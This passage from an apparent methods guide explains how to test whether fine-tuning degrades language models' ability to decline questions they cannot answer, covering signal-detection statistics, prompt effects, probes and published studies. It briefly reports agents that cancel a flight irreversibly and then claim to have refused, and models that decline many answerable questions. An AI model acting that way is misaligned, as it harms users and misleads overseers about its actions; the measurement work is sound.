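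Unlike the M-ratio, meta-I2r does not separately measure the evidence behind the answers. A fall in meta-I2r, like a fall in AUROC, means that confidence has become less informative, either because the model uses less of its evidence or has less evidence to use.

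## Running a fair comparison between checkpoints

A difference in d' or AUROC is evidence about fine-tuning only if nothing else differs between the two tests. The prompt needs particular care, since one added line can more than quadruple the number of questions a model declines. A sound comparison has these steps:

1. Before looking at any results, write down the questions, prompts, confidence signals, grading rules and statistical tests.
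2. Give the original and the fine-tuned checkpoint the same questions in exactly the same prompt text, with the same temperature and length limit.
3. Repeat the test with at least two other wordings.
4. Run the fine-tuning at least three times with different random seeds. The seed determines, among other things, the order of the training examples.
5. Fine-tune control models from the same original on data that should not affect declining.
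6. Label the questions separately for each checkpoint, and grade whole replies without knowing which checkpoint wrote them.
7. Compute d' and c for every checkpoint and wording, then the differences from the original and how uncertain they are.

The seed alone can make a large difference to how often a model answers. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, trained the open model OLMo 3 7B to decline when its chance of being right was below a stated level. Three runs that differed only in their seed answered 30%, 36% and 47% of the questions under one wording.

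The comparison includes a control because any further training can change a model's style and knowledge. The control's training data should match the real training data in size, format and answer length, but contain nothing that resembles a question the model might decline. To make a control for model B, the company could fine-tune the original model on short translations with the same settings. If the control's d' were 1.25, fine-tuning in general would account for 0.12 of the fall in d' from 1.37 to 0.46, and the company's data would account for the other 0.79.

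A stricter control changes only the suspected cause. Laubrock, for instance, used the same 20,000 conversations in every training run and varied only the roughly 2,000 examples added to them.

### Separating training from format

Format is a problem mainly when the original checkpoint is a base model, one not trained as a chat assistant. Base models continue plain text, while chat models normally take input in a chat template, a fixed layout with special markers for the start and end of each turn. If the tester uses each model's usual format, the format changes along with the training, and the tester can't tell which of them caused a difference in the results.

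Using the chat template for both checkpoints may not work either. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), a small base model replied to chat-formatted prompts with gibberish. The researchers gave it plain prompts and kept the chat format for the tuned model, and they acknowledge that their comparison mixes the effect of prompt format with the effect of fine-tuning.

Moon prompted SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, to decline if its chance of being right was below 50%. The grader recorded declines on 72% of the questions for a checkpoint from before SFT and 10% for the SFT checkpoint. But most of the earlier checkpoint's replies hit the length limit, and the grader counted many of these unfinished replies as declines. Moon therefore attributes most of the difference to SFT teaching the model the expected format.

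The remedy is to test both models in both formats, as *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) does. This separates the effect of training (the difference between models within one format) from the effect of format (the difference between formats within one model). When Laubrock asked Gemma 3 12B which textbook summaries an AI had written, d' was 1.64 for the base version and 0.68 for the chat version with the same plain prompt. The chat version's d' fell to 0.27 with its own chat template.

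Format doesn't always matter this much. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) measured how closely models' preferences matched a reference ranking. The chat template greatly increased some tuned models' scores, but those models scored higher than their base versions in both formats.

The original model in the running example is already a chat model, so it can use the same template as models A and B. If the company's training data came with a new template or system message, the problem returns, and the tester should run every checkpoint with both the old and new versions.

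### How strongly wording moves declining

Moon tested a proposal by Adam Kalai and colleagues to state the scoring rule in the prompt. Under this rule, the model should decline if its probability of being right is below t. Declining earns t points, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, so a model that followed the rule would decline more often as t rose.

Moon gave 500 trivia questions to 12 checkpoints, made up of the SFT version and two later versions of each of four small open models. Some prompts had an extra line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." These are the average shares of questions declined:

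| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a t of 0.75, the extra line raised the rate of declining from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. The rate had little room to rise above 93%, but it didn't rise without the line either. Four other versions of the prompt with a t of 0.75 gave rates from 9% to 35%. A sentence that only told the models to say "I don't know" if they didn't know gave 55%.

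Many of the extra declines were false alarms. With the line, the final version of OLMo 3 7B declined 483 of the 500 questions. When Moon told it never to decline, it answered 32% of those 483 correctly.

Training a model to decline doesn't remove this sensitivity. Moon's three fine-tuned OLMo models answered about 1% of questions at a t of 0.75. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised that to 93% to 94%.

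*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) reports a similar effect on logic problems. The researchers asked three commercial models, including GPT-5.4-nano, whether each of 1,000 conclusions was true or false given some premises. Every problem had an answer. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points.

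Replacing "Unknown" with a random word such as "Cerulean" changed the rate by at most 6.2 points. One model wrote that it would choose "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Adding "Unknown" as an answer option to ordinary multiple-choice questions lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

Ling and colleagues then removed the option and repeated the problems the models had declined. The models got about 66% right. Guessing would give 50%, so they probably knew the answers to about 32% of these problems (2 × 0.66 − 1).

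The models chose "Unknown" 85.1% of the time when the premises didn't determine an answer. With that as the hit rate and 34.5% as the false-alarm rate, d' is 1.44 and c is −0.32, so the models could still distinguish fairly well between problems with and without an answer, but they leaned towards choosing "Unknown".

SFT can also change how strongly a model responds to an explicit option to decline. In OLMo 3 7B, adding "Unknown" as an option raised the log-probability of that word by 11.7 in the SFT version and 5.4 in the base version. A test that offers the option could therefore find that SFT made the model decline more often, while a test without it finds that SFT made the model decline less often.

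An answering threshold thus depends on both the model and the prompt. A rise in c from 0.16 to 1.07 after SFT is hard to interpret without the prompt text, and a tester should see the same direction of change under several wordings before attributing it to training. The prompt affects discrimination too. When Laubrock moved the question from after the text to before it, the measured effect of post-training on d' changed by an average of 0.30, compared with an average magnitude of 0.43 for the effect itself.

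### Hidden declines

A model can decline to answer without saying so at the start. If asked who first played a role, it might write two sentences about the play and then say that sources differ, without naming anyone. A program that looks for "I don't know" in the first sentence would count this as an answer.

Without the "I abstain" line, Moon's checkpoints openly declined in the first sentence of 12.7% of their replies at a t of 0.75. Another 7.7% of replies had no phrase such as "I don't know" or "not sure" in the first sentence, but a grading model that read the whole reply judged that it gave no answer. Nearly all declines by three of the four model families were of this second kind, so the first-sentence rule would have missed them.

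The rule also makes the opposite mistake when a reply expresses uncertainty and then gives an answer anyway. This happened in 1.6% of replies overall, but in 11.8% for one OLMo 3 checkpoint. On 240 randomly chosen replies, the grading model matched carefully checked labels 97.1% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the first-sentence rule.

Hidden declines can look like lost discrimination. Suppose a fine-tuned model still declines 70% of unknown questions and 20% of known ones, but the same share of its declines is now hidden as in Moon's checkpoints (7.7 out of every 20.4). The first-sentence rule would give a hit rate of 44% and a false-alarm rate of 12%. Measured d' would fall from 1.37 to 0.99 and c would rise from 0.16 to 0.66, even though only the model's phrasing had changed.

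The "I abstain" line makes nearly every decline explicit, but it also moves the threshold. It's better to keep the intended prompt, grade the whole reply and count unfinished replies separately. For agents, the grader also needs a record of their actions. *AgentAbstain* describes agents that take an irreversible step, such as canceling a flight, and only then claim to have refused. It doesn't count these cases as declining.

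### Checking the method with a known threshold shift

Before comparing checkpoints, the tester should check that the method detects a threshold shift when nothing else has changed. This takes one checkpoint and two or three prompts that differ only in how strongly they encourage declining. Changing the prompt should move c, but d' should stay the same because the model's weights have not changed.

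The prompts should keep both rates well away from 0 and 1, where d' is unreliable. For small models, permission to say "I don't know" is therefore better than Moon's "I abstain" line. Temperature is unsuitable because it changes the answers themselves.

Some evidence suggests that such checks can succeed. When Laubrock told models that a larger share of the texts came from an AI, their criterion usually moved while d' stayed about the same. Dong and colleagues moved the threshold by adding a fixed direction to a model's internal states, which raised a Mistral model's tool-call rate from 37% to 55% of requests. They then trained four models to imitate copies of themselves altered in this way, which built the threshold shift into the weights without significantly changing discrimination. Fine-tuning can therefore produce something close to a pure threshold shift, at least when that is the goal.

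If d' changes between the prompts, the curves may have different widths. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* covers 11 sets of human detection data in which d' was on average 36% higher than a version of d_a based on response times. The gap was larger for people who needed more evidence before reporting a signal. When the widths differ, the tester should compare checkpoints by d_a or AUROC. The prompt may also have changed how the model examines the question, in which case the tester needs a different prompt for the check.

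The tester can also use the same prompts for a comparison that doesn't depend on the widths. The tester adjusts the prompt until the original model declines 35% of unknown questions, as models A and B do, and then measures its false-alarm rate, the share of known questions it declines. If that rate is about 4%, a threshold shift is enough to explain model A's behavior.

### Standard errors

Since d' comes from a limited number of questions, it has a sampling error. Its variance is approximately

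var(d') = H(1 − H) / (N_u × φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F) / (N_k × φ(z(F))²)

N_u and N_k are the numbers of unknown and known questions, and φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a given point. The standard error is the square root of the variance. *The conditional approach to evaluating detection performance* gives an example with 14 trials of each kind, where d' is 1.13 and its standard error is 0.50.

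With 500 questions of each kind, the original model's two terms are 0.0035 and 0.0041, so the standard error is about 0.09. For model A the terms are 0.0033 and 0.0103, which gives a standard error of about 0.12. Most of model A's uncertainty comes from its false-alarm rate, which depends on only 20 declined questions.

If the two checkpoints had answered different questions, the variances of their d' estimates would add. The difference in d' between the original and model A would then be 0.00 ± 0.29 (95% confidence interval), so model A could have lost a fifth of its discrimination without the test detecting it. Model B's loss is 0.91 ± 0.24.

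Using the same questions for both checkpoints reduces the uncertainty, because an unusually easy or hard set of questions affects both in similar ways. The formula ignores this, but paired resampling takes it into account:

1. Draw 1,000 questions at random from the 1,000 in the test, allowing repeats. For each one, keep the labels and decisions of both checkpoints.
2. Compute both d' values and their difference.
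3. Repeat this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

If the two checkpoints have the same known and unknown questions, and the original also declined every question that model A declines, the interval shrinks from 0.29 to about 0.22 on either side. Several versions of one question aren't independent, so if the test contains them, the tester should draw them together.

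Resampling questions doesn't measure the variation between training runs, and adding questions can't make up for having too few runs. Suppose three seeds give d' values of 1.25, 1.37 and 1.49. The standard error of their mean is 0.07, but with three runs the 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors on either side of the mean, or about 0.30.

### Testing whether discrimination is unchanged

Finding no significant change in d' does not show that discrimination survived, because a small test can miss even a large loss. With 30 questions of each kind, model B's loss of 0.91 would have an interval of ±0.98, so it would not be significant.

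To show that discrimination is preserved, the tester needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any change large enough to matter. The tester first chooses a margin, the smallest change in d' that matters in practice. For the original model, a loss of 0.3 would lower the hit rate from 70% to 59% at the same false-alarm rate. If the company considers that the smallest important loss, the margin is 0.3. It has to choose the margin before seeing the results, since otherwise it could pick one just wide enough to pass.

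The tester then computes a 90% confidence interval for the difference in d'. If the whole interval lies between −0.3 and 0.3, the test supports equivalence at the 5% level. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, one for a loss and one for a gain, each with a 5% error rate.

Model A's unpaired 90% interval runs from −0.24 to 0.24, so it passes. With a margin of 0.2, that interval would fail, but the paired interval, about −0.19 to 0.19, would just pass. Model B's interval runs from a loss of 0.71 to 1.11, entirely outside both margins.

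Model A passes partly because its measured difference happens to be zero. With 500 questions of each kind and a margin of 0.3, a model like A with truly unchanged discrimination would pass the unpaired test only about 32% of the time and the paired one about 69% of the time. To pass 80% of the time, it would need about 1,000 questions of each kind for the unpaired test or 600 for the paired one.

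Moon fixed margins in advance for some comparisons. For example, Moon would conclude that raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 had no meaningful effect on declining if the upper end of the interval was below 3 points. The interval was −1.2 to −0.4 points, which rules out a meaningful rise. In a comparison without a fixed margin, Moon treated an interval that included zero as inconclusive.

A tester should do the same when an interval includes zero but extends beyond the margin. If an interval excludes zero but lies entirely within the margin, discrimination has changed, but too little to matter for the company's purpose.

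## Checking whether internal states still separate known from unknown

Model B's d' fell from 1.37 to 0.46, far more than sampling error can explain, but its replies don't show where the loss occurred. A language model processes a question in several dozen layers. Each layer produces an internal state for every token, which is a list of several thousand numbers. The last layer's state at the final token determines how the reply begins. SFT may have made these states alike for known and unknown questions, or it may have left them distinct but stopped the model from using the difference when it replies. Either change would lower d', and answer probability and stated confidence can't distinguish between them because they are outputs too.

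The tester therefore has to look at the internal states, which requires access to the model's weights.

### Training a probe and reusing it

A probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict a label from an internal state. It multiplies each number in the state by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Training sets the weights so that unknown questions get higher scores than known ones. To compare two checkpoints, the tester can proceed as follows:

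1. Give both checkpoints the same questions in the same prompt, and record the internal state at the last token before the reply, at every layer.
2. Keep the questions that both checkpoints know and those that neither knows.
3. Train a probe on the original model's states and measure its AUROC on questions left out of the training. Different versions of one question should stay together, either in training or in testing.
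4. Train and test a new probe on the fine-tuned model's states in the same way.
5. Apply the original model's probe, unchanged, to the fine-tuned model's states for the left-out questions.

If a linear probe trained on the fine-tuned model works as well as the original probe did on the original model, the internal states still separate known from unknown questions. If the original probe also works on the fine-tuned model, the information is encoded in much the same way as before. If only the new probe works, the encoding has changed, and later layers that relied on the old encoding may no longer use the information. If both probes fail on the fine-tuned model, the distinction is either gone or encoded in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

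Probes trained before fine-tuning can still work well after extensive fine-tuning. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models to recognize harmful requests, then applied them to versions that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples. Fine-tuning had rotated the direction between the average safe prompt and the average unsafe one by 30 to 35 degrees, yet the probes' AUROCs changed by no more than 0.011 from their original values of 0.88 to 0.93. When the AUROCs are converted to d', the old probes achieve 88% to 98% of the separation that newly trained probes do. The angle alone would predict 82% to 86%, so it's better to test the old probe than to infer its performance from how far the direction has rotated.

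The tester should compare probes by AUROC and ignore their default cutoffs. Tsatsos's probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of a set of harmless requests that sounded dangerous on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the fine-tuned models.

### Evidence that the distinction survives fine-tuning

Shi and colleagues used this method in November 2025. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, and the model's honesty scores fell. They then trained probes to separate FalseQA's false-premise questions from its answerable ones. Probes trained on the fine-tuned model had high AUROCs at every layer, and probes trained on the original model still had high AUROCs when applied to the fine-tuned one. The result held whether fine-tuning had updated all of the weights or only a small set of added ones.

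Shi and colleagues also trained the fine-tuned model on examples of declining, and its honesty recovered substantially within 60 gradient steps. They took the fast recovery as further evidence that SFT damages only self-expression, and designed a repair that restores the original weights of selected neurons.

Their scores for this kind of retraining suggest a less encouraging explanation of the recovery. F1 on FalseQA rose from 56.5 to 68.6, but the gap between the hit and false-alarm rates shrank from 23.3 to 20.9 points. If the test kept FalseQA's even split between false and true premises, F1 and the gap are enough to work out both rates:

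| | After SFT on HotpotQA | After retraining to decline |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 50% | 86% |
| False-alarm rate | 26% | 65% |
| d' | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| c | 0.32 | −0.75 |

The retraining moved the threshold a long way but hardly changed d'. The model declined most questions of both kinds, including about two thirds of those it should have answered. This recovery is therefore weak evidence about self-knowledge. Finding out whether SFT had lowered d' would require the original model's rates on the same questions.

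### Probes that detect the question instead of the knowledge

The probe results have a different weakness. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) point out in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* that an internal state contains information about the question as well as about the model. They criticize SelfAware because its labels depend only on the question. "Do you like to go to the mountains?" is labeled unanswerable no matter how much a model knows about mountains, so sorting such questions requires reading comprehension but no self-knowledge.

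The same objection applies to FalseQA. A question about tigers' eggs combines words that rarely go together, and Hu and colleagues describe their questions as outside the natural distribution of text. Because SFT doesn't change the questions, a probe that detects these odd combinations could keep working on the fine-tuned model even if the model's internal states no longer separated ordinary factual questions it can answer correctly from those it can't.

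Ordinary questions labeled by sampling are better, but a probe can use shortcuts on them too. Seo and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B's accuracy on one set of factual questions was close to 0% in some subject areas and close to 100% in others, so a probe could predict most of the model's errors just by identifying the subject. HotpotQA mixes open questions with two-choice questions, which a model can get right half the time by guessing.

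A tester can check for such shortcuts by training a second classifier on the question text alone. Testers usually count the words or short letter sequences in each question, give rare ones more weight, and fit the same kind of linear classifier as the probe to the same training questions. Seo and colleagues estimate self-awareness as the probe's score minus the score achievable from question information alone. If the probe has an AUROC of 0.83 and the text classifier has 0.81, the probe's score is little evidence of self-knowledge.

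In *FactCheckmate* (2024), classifiers that saw only the question predicted a model's errors with close to 50% accuracy, while classifiers trained on internal states exceeded 70%. Tsatsos's probes beat the best text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on prompts written so that alarming words appeared in both safe and unsafe requests, and by 0.03 to 0.20 on prompts from another source.

Word counts may also be too weak a baseline for FalseQA, whose paired questions differ by only a few words. A stricter baseline is a probe trained to predict the tested model's labels from a different model's internal states. Those states capture the meaning of the question but contain much less information about what the tested model knows. Shi and colleagues' AUROCs would be much stronger evidence if they clearly exceeded both baselines.

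### Information that the model has but doesn't use

Even when a probe detects real self-knowledge, the model may not use it. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* examines math and code questions with no valid answer, such as the value of cot(−540°), which is undefined. In 11 models, a single direction in the internal states separated these from answerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.94, but the models still often answered the invalid questions.

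To test whether the direction could affect replies, the researchers steered the models by adding multiples of it to their internal states as they wrote. In the clearest cases, this was 33 to 52 percentage points more likely than steering along random directions to change whether the model treated the question as invalid. The models could therefore act on this information, although they often didn't without steering.

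The direction was also nearly perpendicular to the one that makes models refuse harmful requests, even in the base models. A gap between internal states and replies may therefore predate SFT, so the tester should run both the probe and the steering test on the original model too. If steering toward "unknown" makes the original model decline but no longer affects the fine-tuned one, SFT has probably weakened the link between the internal state and the reply.

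### Evidence that fine-tuning displaces internal states

Shen and colleagues' plots, by contrast, suggest that fine-tuning removed the separation. They plotted each question's final-layer state at the last token along the directions in which the states for their unanswerable questions varied most. Before fine-tuning, questions about common facts lay apart from questions about made-up contracts and made-up authors. After full fine-tuning on the contracts, the common facts and the newly learned contracts overlapped completely with the made-up authors, whom the model had never encountered. *Don't Make It Up*, the 2025 workshop version of the work, attributes the loss of "ignorance awareness" to this displacement of the states.

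Overlap in a plot is weaker evidence of lost separation than a failed probe. The plot shows only a few of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama's internal states, and two groups that overlap in those dimensions may be far apart in others. Its axes also come from unanswerable questions alone, so they may not be the ones that best separate known from unknown.

The researchers' experiments with SEAT, their method for preventing the displacement, offer a more direct test. SEAT freezes 80% of the model's weights, chosen at random, which limits how far the internal states can move. It also replaces the subject of each training question with an invented name and penalizes the model if its reply to the altered question differs from the original model's. Shen and colleagues trained Llama on the contracts with each part separately and with both, then scored how well it admitted ignorance on the unanswerable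 questions:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary full fine-tuning | 0.000 |
| Invented names only | 0.630 |
| Frozen weights only | 0.806 |
| Both | 0.954 |

Models trained with SEAT still answered 99.1% of factual questions correctly, so they weren't declining everything. Freezing weights limited the displacement of internal states and preserved declining, which supports the claim that displacement matters. But a pure threshold shift could also displace the states. Training on invented names is weaker evidence about the cause because it directly teaches the model to keep its old replies to unfamiliar names.

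Shi et al. and Shen et al. used different training data, test questions and methods, so both could be right about their own models. The obvious next experiment is to train probes on a model fine-tuned on the contracts, using ordinary known and unknown questions that a text classifier can't tell apart.

### Answers that reverse the evidence

In November 2026, Laubrock compared internal states and answers more thoroughly, though for a different kind of judgment. He asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a human or an AI. The evidence is in the text, so the model doesn't have to recall facts. Probes separated the two classes well, with a median d' of 1.35 for short chat messages and 3.70 for textbook summaries, but the models' answers were often close to chance. Classifiers based on word frequencies did as well as the probes or better, so the probes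 had found ordinary differences in style.

Post-training lowered the d' of the answers by 0.34 on average (95% CI 0.11 to 0.56). The average d' fell in all six families, though only slightly in two. Three of the base models had checkpoints from every stage of post-training. In two of them, OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5, d' on textbook summaries dropped during SFT. For Apertus, it fell from 0.43 to −0.04 and then stayed near zero.

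Probes trained on the base model worked almost as well on the post-trained models' states at the words of the text, where their d' fell by at most 0.15 on average at any depth. At the position where the answer forms, their d' fell by 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper layers. Newly trained probes recovered much of this loss, but in four of the six families they still did worse on some texts than the original probes had on the base model. Post-training had therefore rearranged the information at the answer position and, in some models, reduced it.

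The post-trained Qwen3 8B did worse than chance on newspaper articles, with a d' of −1.01, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.24. In about three quarters of the pairs of one human and one AI text, it leaned more strongly towards "AI" for the human text. Moving the threshold can't cause this, because it changes which texts the model calls AI but not how the model ranks them, and an AUROC below 0.5 means that the ranking is mostly reversed. If the AUROC for declining were below 0.5, the model would be more inclined to decline questions it knew than questions it didn't, so some cue related to knowledge would still be affecting its replies, but in the wrong direction.

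To locate the change, Laubrock then used model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another. When the first 8 of Apertus's 32 layers came from the SFT version and the rest from the base model, d' on the textbook summaries fell from 0.43 to −0.50. This shows that changes in the early layers were enough to ruin the judgment. However, the SFT version itself scored −0.04, so stitching also added errors.

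Activation patching runs one checkpoint with some of its internal states replaced by another's. Halfway through Apertus's layers, giving the SFT version the base model's states for the question that followed the text raised d' from −0.04 to 0.41. Replacing the states for the text had almost no effect. At that depth, the models differed in what they had drawn from the text when processing the question. In lower layers, the states for the text also carried part of the difference, so the text representation had partly changed too.

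SFT had the opposite effect on negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes identified the true statements perfectly in the base models of OLMo 2 and Apertus, but d' for the answers was only 0.80 and −0.88. After SFT, d' rose to 3.36 and 4.54, the highest value the test could register. In OLMo 2, patching the SFT version's states for the statement into the base model transferred up to 82% of the improvement. SFT had therefore changed the representation in a way that affected the answers, although the probes were perfect both before and after, so a high AUROC does not rule out such a change.

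### What fast relearning can teach

Laubrock also fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model with about 2,000 authorship judgments of news texts. The d' values for three other kinds of text were:

| Added judgments | Newspaper articles | Textbook summaries | Chat messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correct labels | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Random labels | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |

The model learned from the correct labels to use cues that identify AI-written news. Some of those cues indicate the wrong label in chat messages. The model's answers on those messages became worse than chance, but probes could still separate the messages about as well as before.

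*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports that training models to predict their own accuracy raised the correlation between confidence and accuracy from 0.04 to 0.73, although the method of eliciting confidence also changed. The signals behind the new confidence depended on how similar the test questions were to the training questions. Sixty steps of training a model to decline questions could similarly teach it a rule that works only for questions like the training examples.

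A relearning test needs a control model trained on the same examples with the known and unknown labels shuffled. Both models should answer questions from other sources. If the control also declines more often, some of the recovery is a threshold shift. If d' recovers only on questions resembling the training set, the model has probably learned a new rule.

### Connecting uncertainty to what the model reports

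*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (ICML 2026) tested whether training can improve how well a model reports its uncertainty. Llama-3.1-8B answered multiple-choice questions and rated its confidence in a separate pass. Before any further training, its ratings matched how certain it had been when choosing among the options better than chance. The match improved after instruction tuning and again after fine-tuning on the task.

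The researchers also used the Delegate Game, in which a model either answers a question or hands it over. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) describes the game as designed to discourage models from judging difficulty by surface cues. Fine-tuning on answer-or-delegate choices alone also improved the confidence ratings. Altering the relevant directions in the internal states changed the ratings but left answer accuracy largely the same.

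This is good evidence that training can connect existing uncertainty to different kinds of report. But the study measured an improvement, so it doesn't show that SFT on ordinary answers breaks the connection. It also compared the ratings with the model's own uncertainty, which can be low even when the model is wrong.

### Splitting the loss into a threshold part and a readout part

Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, provide a way to measure how much is lost at each step. They asked five speech models whether a speaker sounded happy, sad, angry or neutral. For each model they measured four accuracies:

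- A_gen, the accuracy of the model's actual answers.
- A_opt, the accuracy of always taking the option with the highest raw score.
- A_aff, the accuracy of the best linear rule fitted to the differences between those scores.
- A_state, the accuracy of a linear probe on the full internal state at the same token.

The total loss is then the sum of three gaps:

A_state − A_gen = (A_opt − A_gen) + (A_aff − A_opt) + (A_state − A_aff)

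The gap A_opt − A_gen measures the effect of formatting problems, such as replies that aren't among the options, and it was practically zero. The decision-rule gap, A_aff − A_opt, measures what a better rule could recover from the same scores. The readout gap, A_state − A_aff, measures what the internal state contains beyond those scores.

Across two sets of recordings, the models answered correctly 47% of the time on average, while probes of their internal states were correct 75% of the time. On one set, Qwen2-Audio's accuracy was 70%, compared with 90% for the best decision rule applied to its answer scores and 96% for the probe, so most of the gap came from the decision rule. Phi-4-MM's figures were 28%, 35% and 72%, so most of its gap came from the readout, the step that turns internal states into scores. Correcting for each model's general preference among the options, without using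 any labels, raised accuracy in all ten cases, by 1 to 14 points. This correction can't recover information lost in the readout, because that information isn't in the scores.

The same split works for known and unknown questions if the prompt allows only two one-word replies, one for answering and one for declining. The two replies then give a single score difference, and the best linear rule is the best cutoff on it, with the direction reversed if the scores are below chance. The decision-rule gap measures how much accuracy the model loses because its threshold is misplaced.

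Suppose the running example uses such a prompt, the curves are equally wide, and a probe on the original model is right 78% of the time. Model B could then have either of two faults:

| | Original | Model A | Model B, broken readout | Model B, lost representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual decisions | 75.0% | 65.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% |
| Best cutoff | 75.3% | 75.3% | 59.0% | 59.0% |
| Probe | 78.0% | 78.0% | 78.0% | 60.0% |
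| Decision-rule gap | 0.3 | 9.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Readout gap | 2.7 | 2.7 | 19.0 | 1.0 |

All of model A's extra loss is in the decision-rule gap. Both versions of model B make the same decisions and have the same best cutoff, so only the probe distinguishes them.

The tester should fit the cutoff and the probe on different questions from those used for scoring, with equal numbers of known and unknown questions. The tester should also check that d' falls as it did with ordinary replies, because the two-word prompt may itself change how the model declines. The same table should include the result from a text classifier, because if it also reached 78%, the 19-point readout gap could come entirely from information about the questions.

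A gap that passes this check may still reflect information that has little effect on the model's answers. Peng and Nuchged took pairs of recordings with the same speaker and words but different emotions, and copied emotion-related parts of the internal state from one to the other. Copying parts that lay outside the directions that determine the option scores changed the answer at most 2 percentage points more often than copying random parts did. The equivalent test for model B is to patch in the original model's states at the positions after the question, while keeping model B's own states for the question itself. If d' rises back towards 1.37, model B's question states still contain usable information about what the model knows.

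## What studies of fine-tuning have found

A direct test would label questions as known or unknown separately for each checkpoint, then report d' (discrimination) and c (threshold) before and after SFT. None of the studies below does all of this, though one that does may exist. Some count only how often a model declines. Others have the model answer every question and check whether its confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Laubrock measured both discrimination and threshold, but for judging who wrote a text, and Dong and colleagues measured both for deciding whether to call a tool.

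### Decisions to decline

Shen and colleagues' score of zero on invented things is a hit rate without a false-alarm rate.

Li, Tang and Yang (2024), in *Know the Unknown*, reported a more informative case with Llama2-7B-Chat, now an old model. Each of their 6,640 test questions came with a passage. For half the questions, the passage was on the right subject but lacked the answer, for instance because it covered a different date. The researchers prompted the model to reply "Not Provided" if the passage was insufficient.

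They first trained the model on 646 examples to judge whether a passage was "Sufficient" or "Insufficient", then on 300 ordinary questions from HotpotQA, all of which had answers. For comparison, they trained a copy on the HotpotQA questions alone.

| Training | Known questions answered correctly | Unknown questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 58.3% |
| Sufficiency judgments | 52.4% | 84.4% |
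| Sufficiency judgments, then HotpotQA | 77.0% | 20.9% |
| HotpotQA only | 77.5% | 58.3% |

After both steps, the model declined only 20.9% of unknown questions, but its score for recognizing uncertainty stayed at 66.7%. If the model could no longer detect that an answer was missing, that score should have fallen sharply too. Li and colleagues conclude that the model had stopped following the instruction to decline. That instruction never applied to the HotpotQA questions, so the model could learn to ignore it.

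This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model's willingness to decline changed. The two scores come from different prompts, and the first training step had trained the model to make the exact judgment that the recognition test required. The model might have kept that skill without being able to use it in an ordinary reply.

The false-alarm rate is also missing for the model that collapsed. Before training, the model declined 12.2% of known questions, which gives a d' of 1.37 and a c of 0.48. After both steps, it answered 77.0% of known questions correctly, so it could have declined between 0% and 23% of them. If it declined 1.4%, d' would be about the same as before and only the threshold would have moved, but if it declined 23%, d' would be about zero.

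Training on HotpotQA alone left the rate of declining at 58.3%, so the 300 answerable questions caused the collapse only in combination with the earlier training. "Unknown" here also means that the passage lacks the answer, which a model can detect from the text regardless of its prior knowledge of the subject.

### Ranking answers by confidence

*Confident in a Confidence Score* studies six models, from the small BART to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, fine-tuned on English–Afrikaans translation, reading comprehension (SQuAD) and school math (GSM8K). It tests 12 confidence scores for each model and task, for a total of 216 combinations. After SFT, ranking quality was worse in 112 combinations (43 significantly) and better in 104 (47 significantly).

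They measured ranking with the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which also works for outputs such as translations that are better or worse instead of right or wrong. The tester discards outputs one by one, starting with the least confident, and tracks the average quality of those that remain. The ratio is

PRR = (A_conf − A_random) / (A_oracle − A_random)

A_conf is the area under the resulting curve. A_random is the area for discarding outputs at random, and A_oracle is the area for discarding the worst ones first. A PRR of 1 means the ranking is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than random.

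In the earlier example of ten answers, the tester can discard from zero to nine of them. The accuracy of the remaining answers, averaged over these ten cases, is 0.728 if the tester discards the least confident answers first, 0.5 if the tester discards at random, and 0.823 if the ranking is perfect. The PRR is therefore 0.228/0.323, or 0.71.

Like the AUROC, the PRR uses only the order of the confidence values, so a threshold shift can't change it. But the order can change for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge. On SQuAD and GSM8K, confidence was slightly higher for outputs that resembled the training data. With BART and Flan-T5, many pairs of outputs switched from the right confidence order to the wrong one even though their quality hadn't changed. The PRR also changes if training alters which answers are good.

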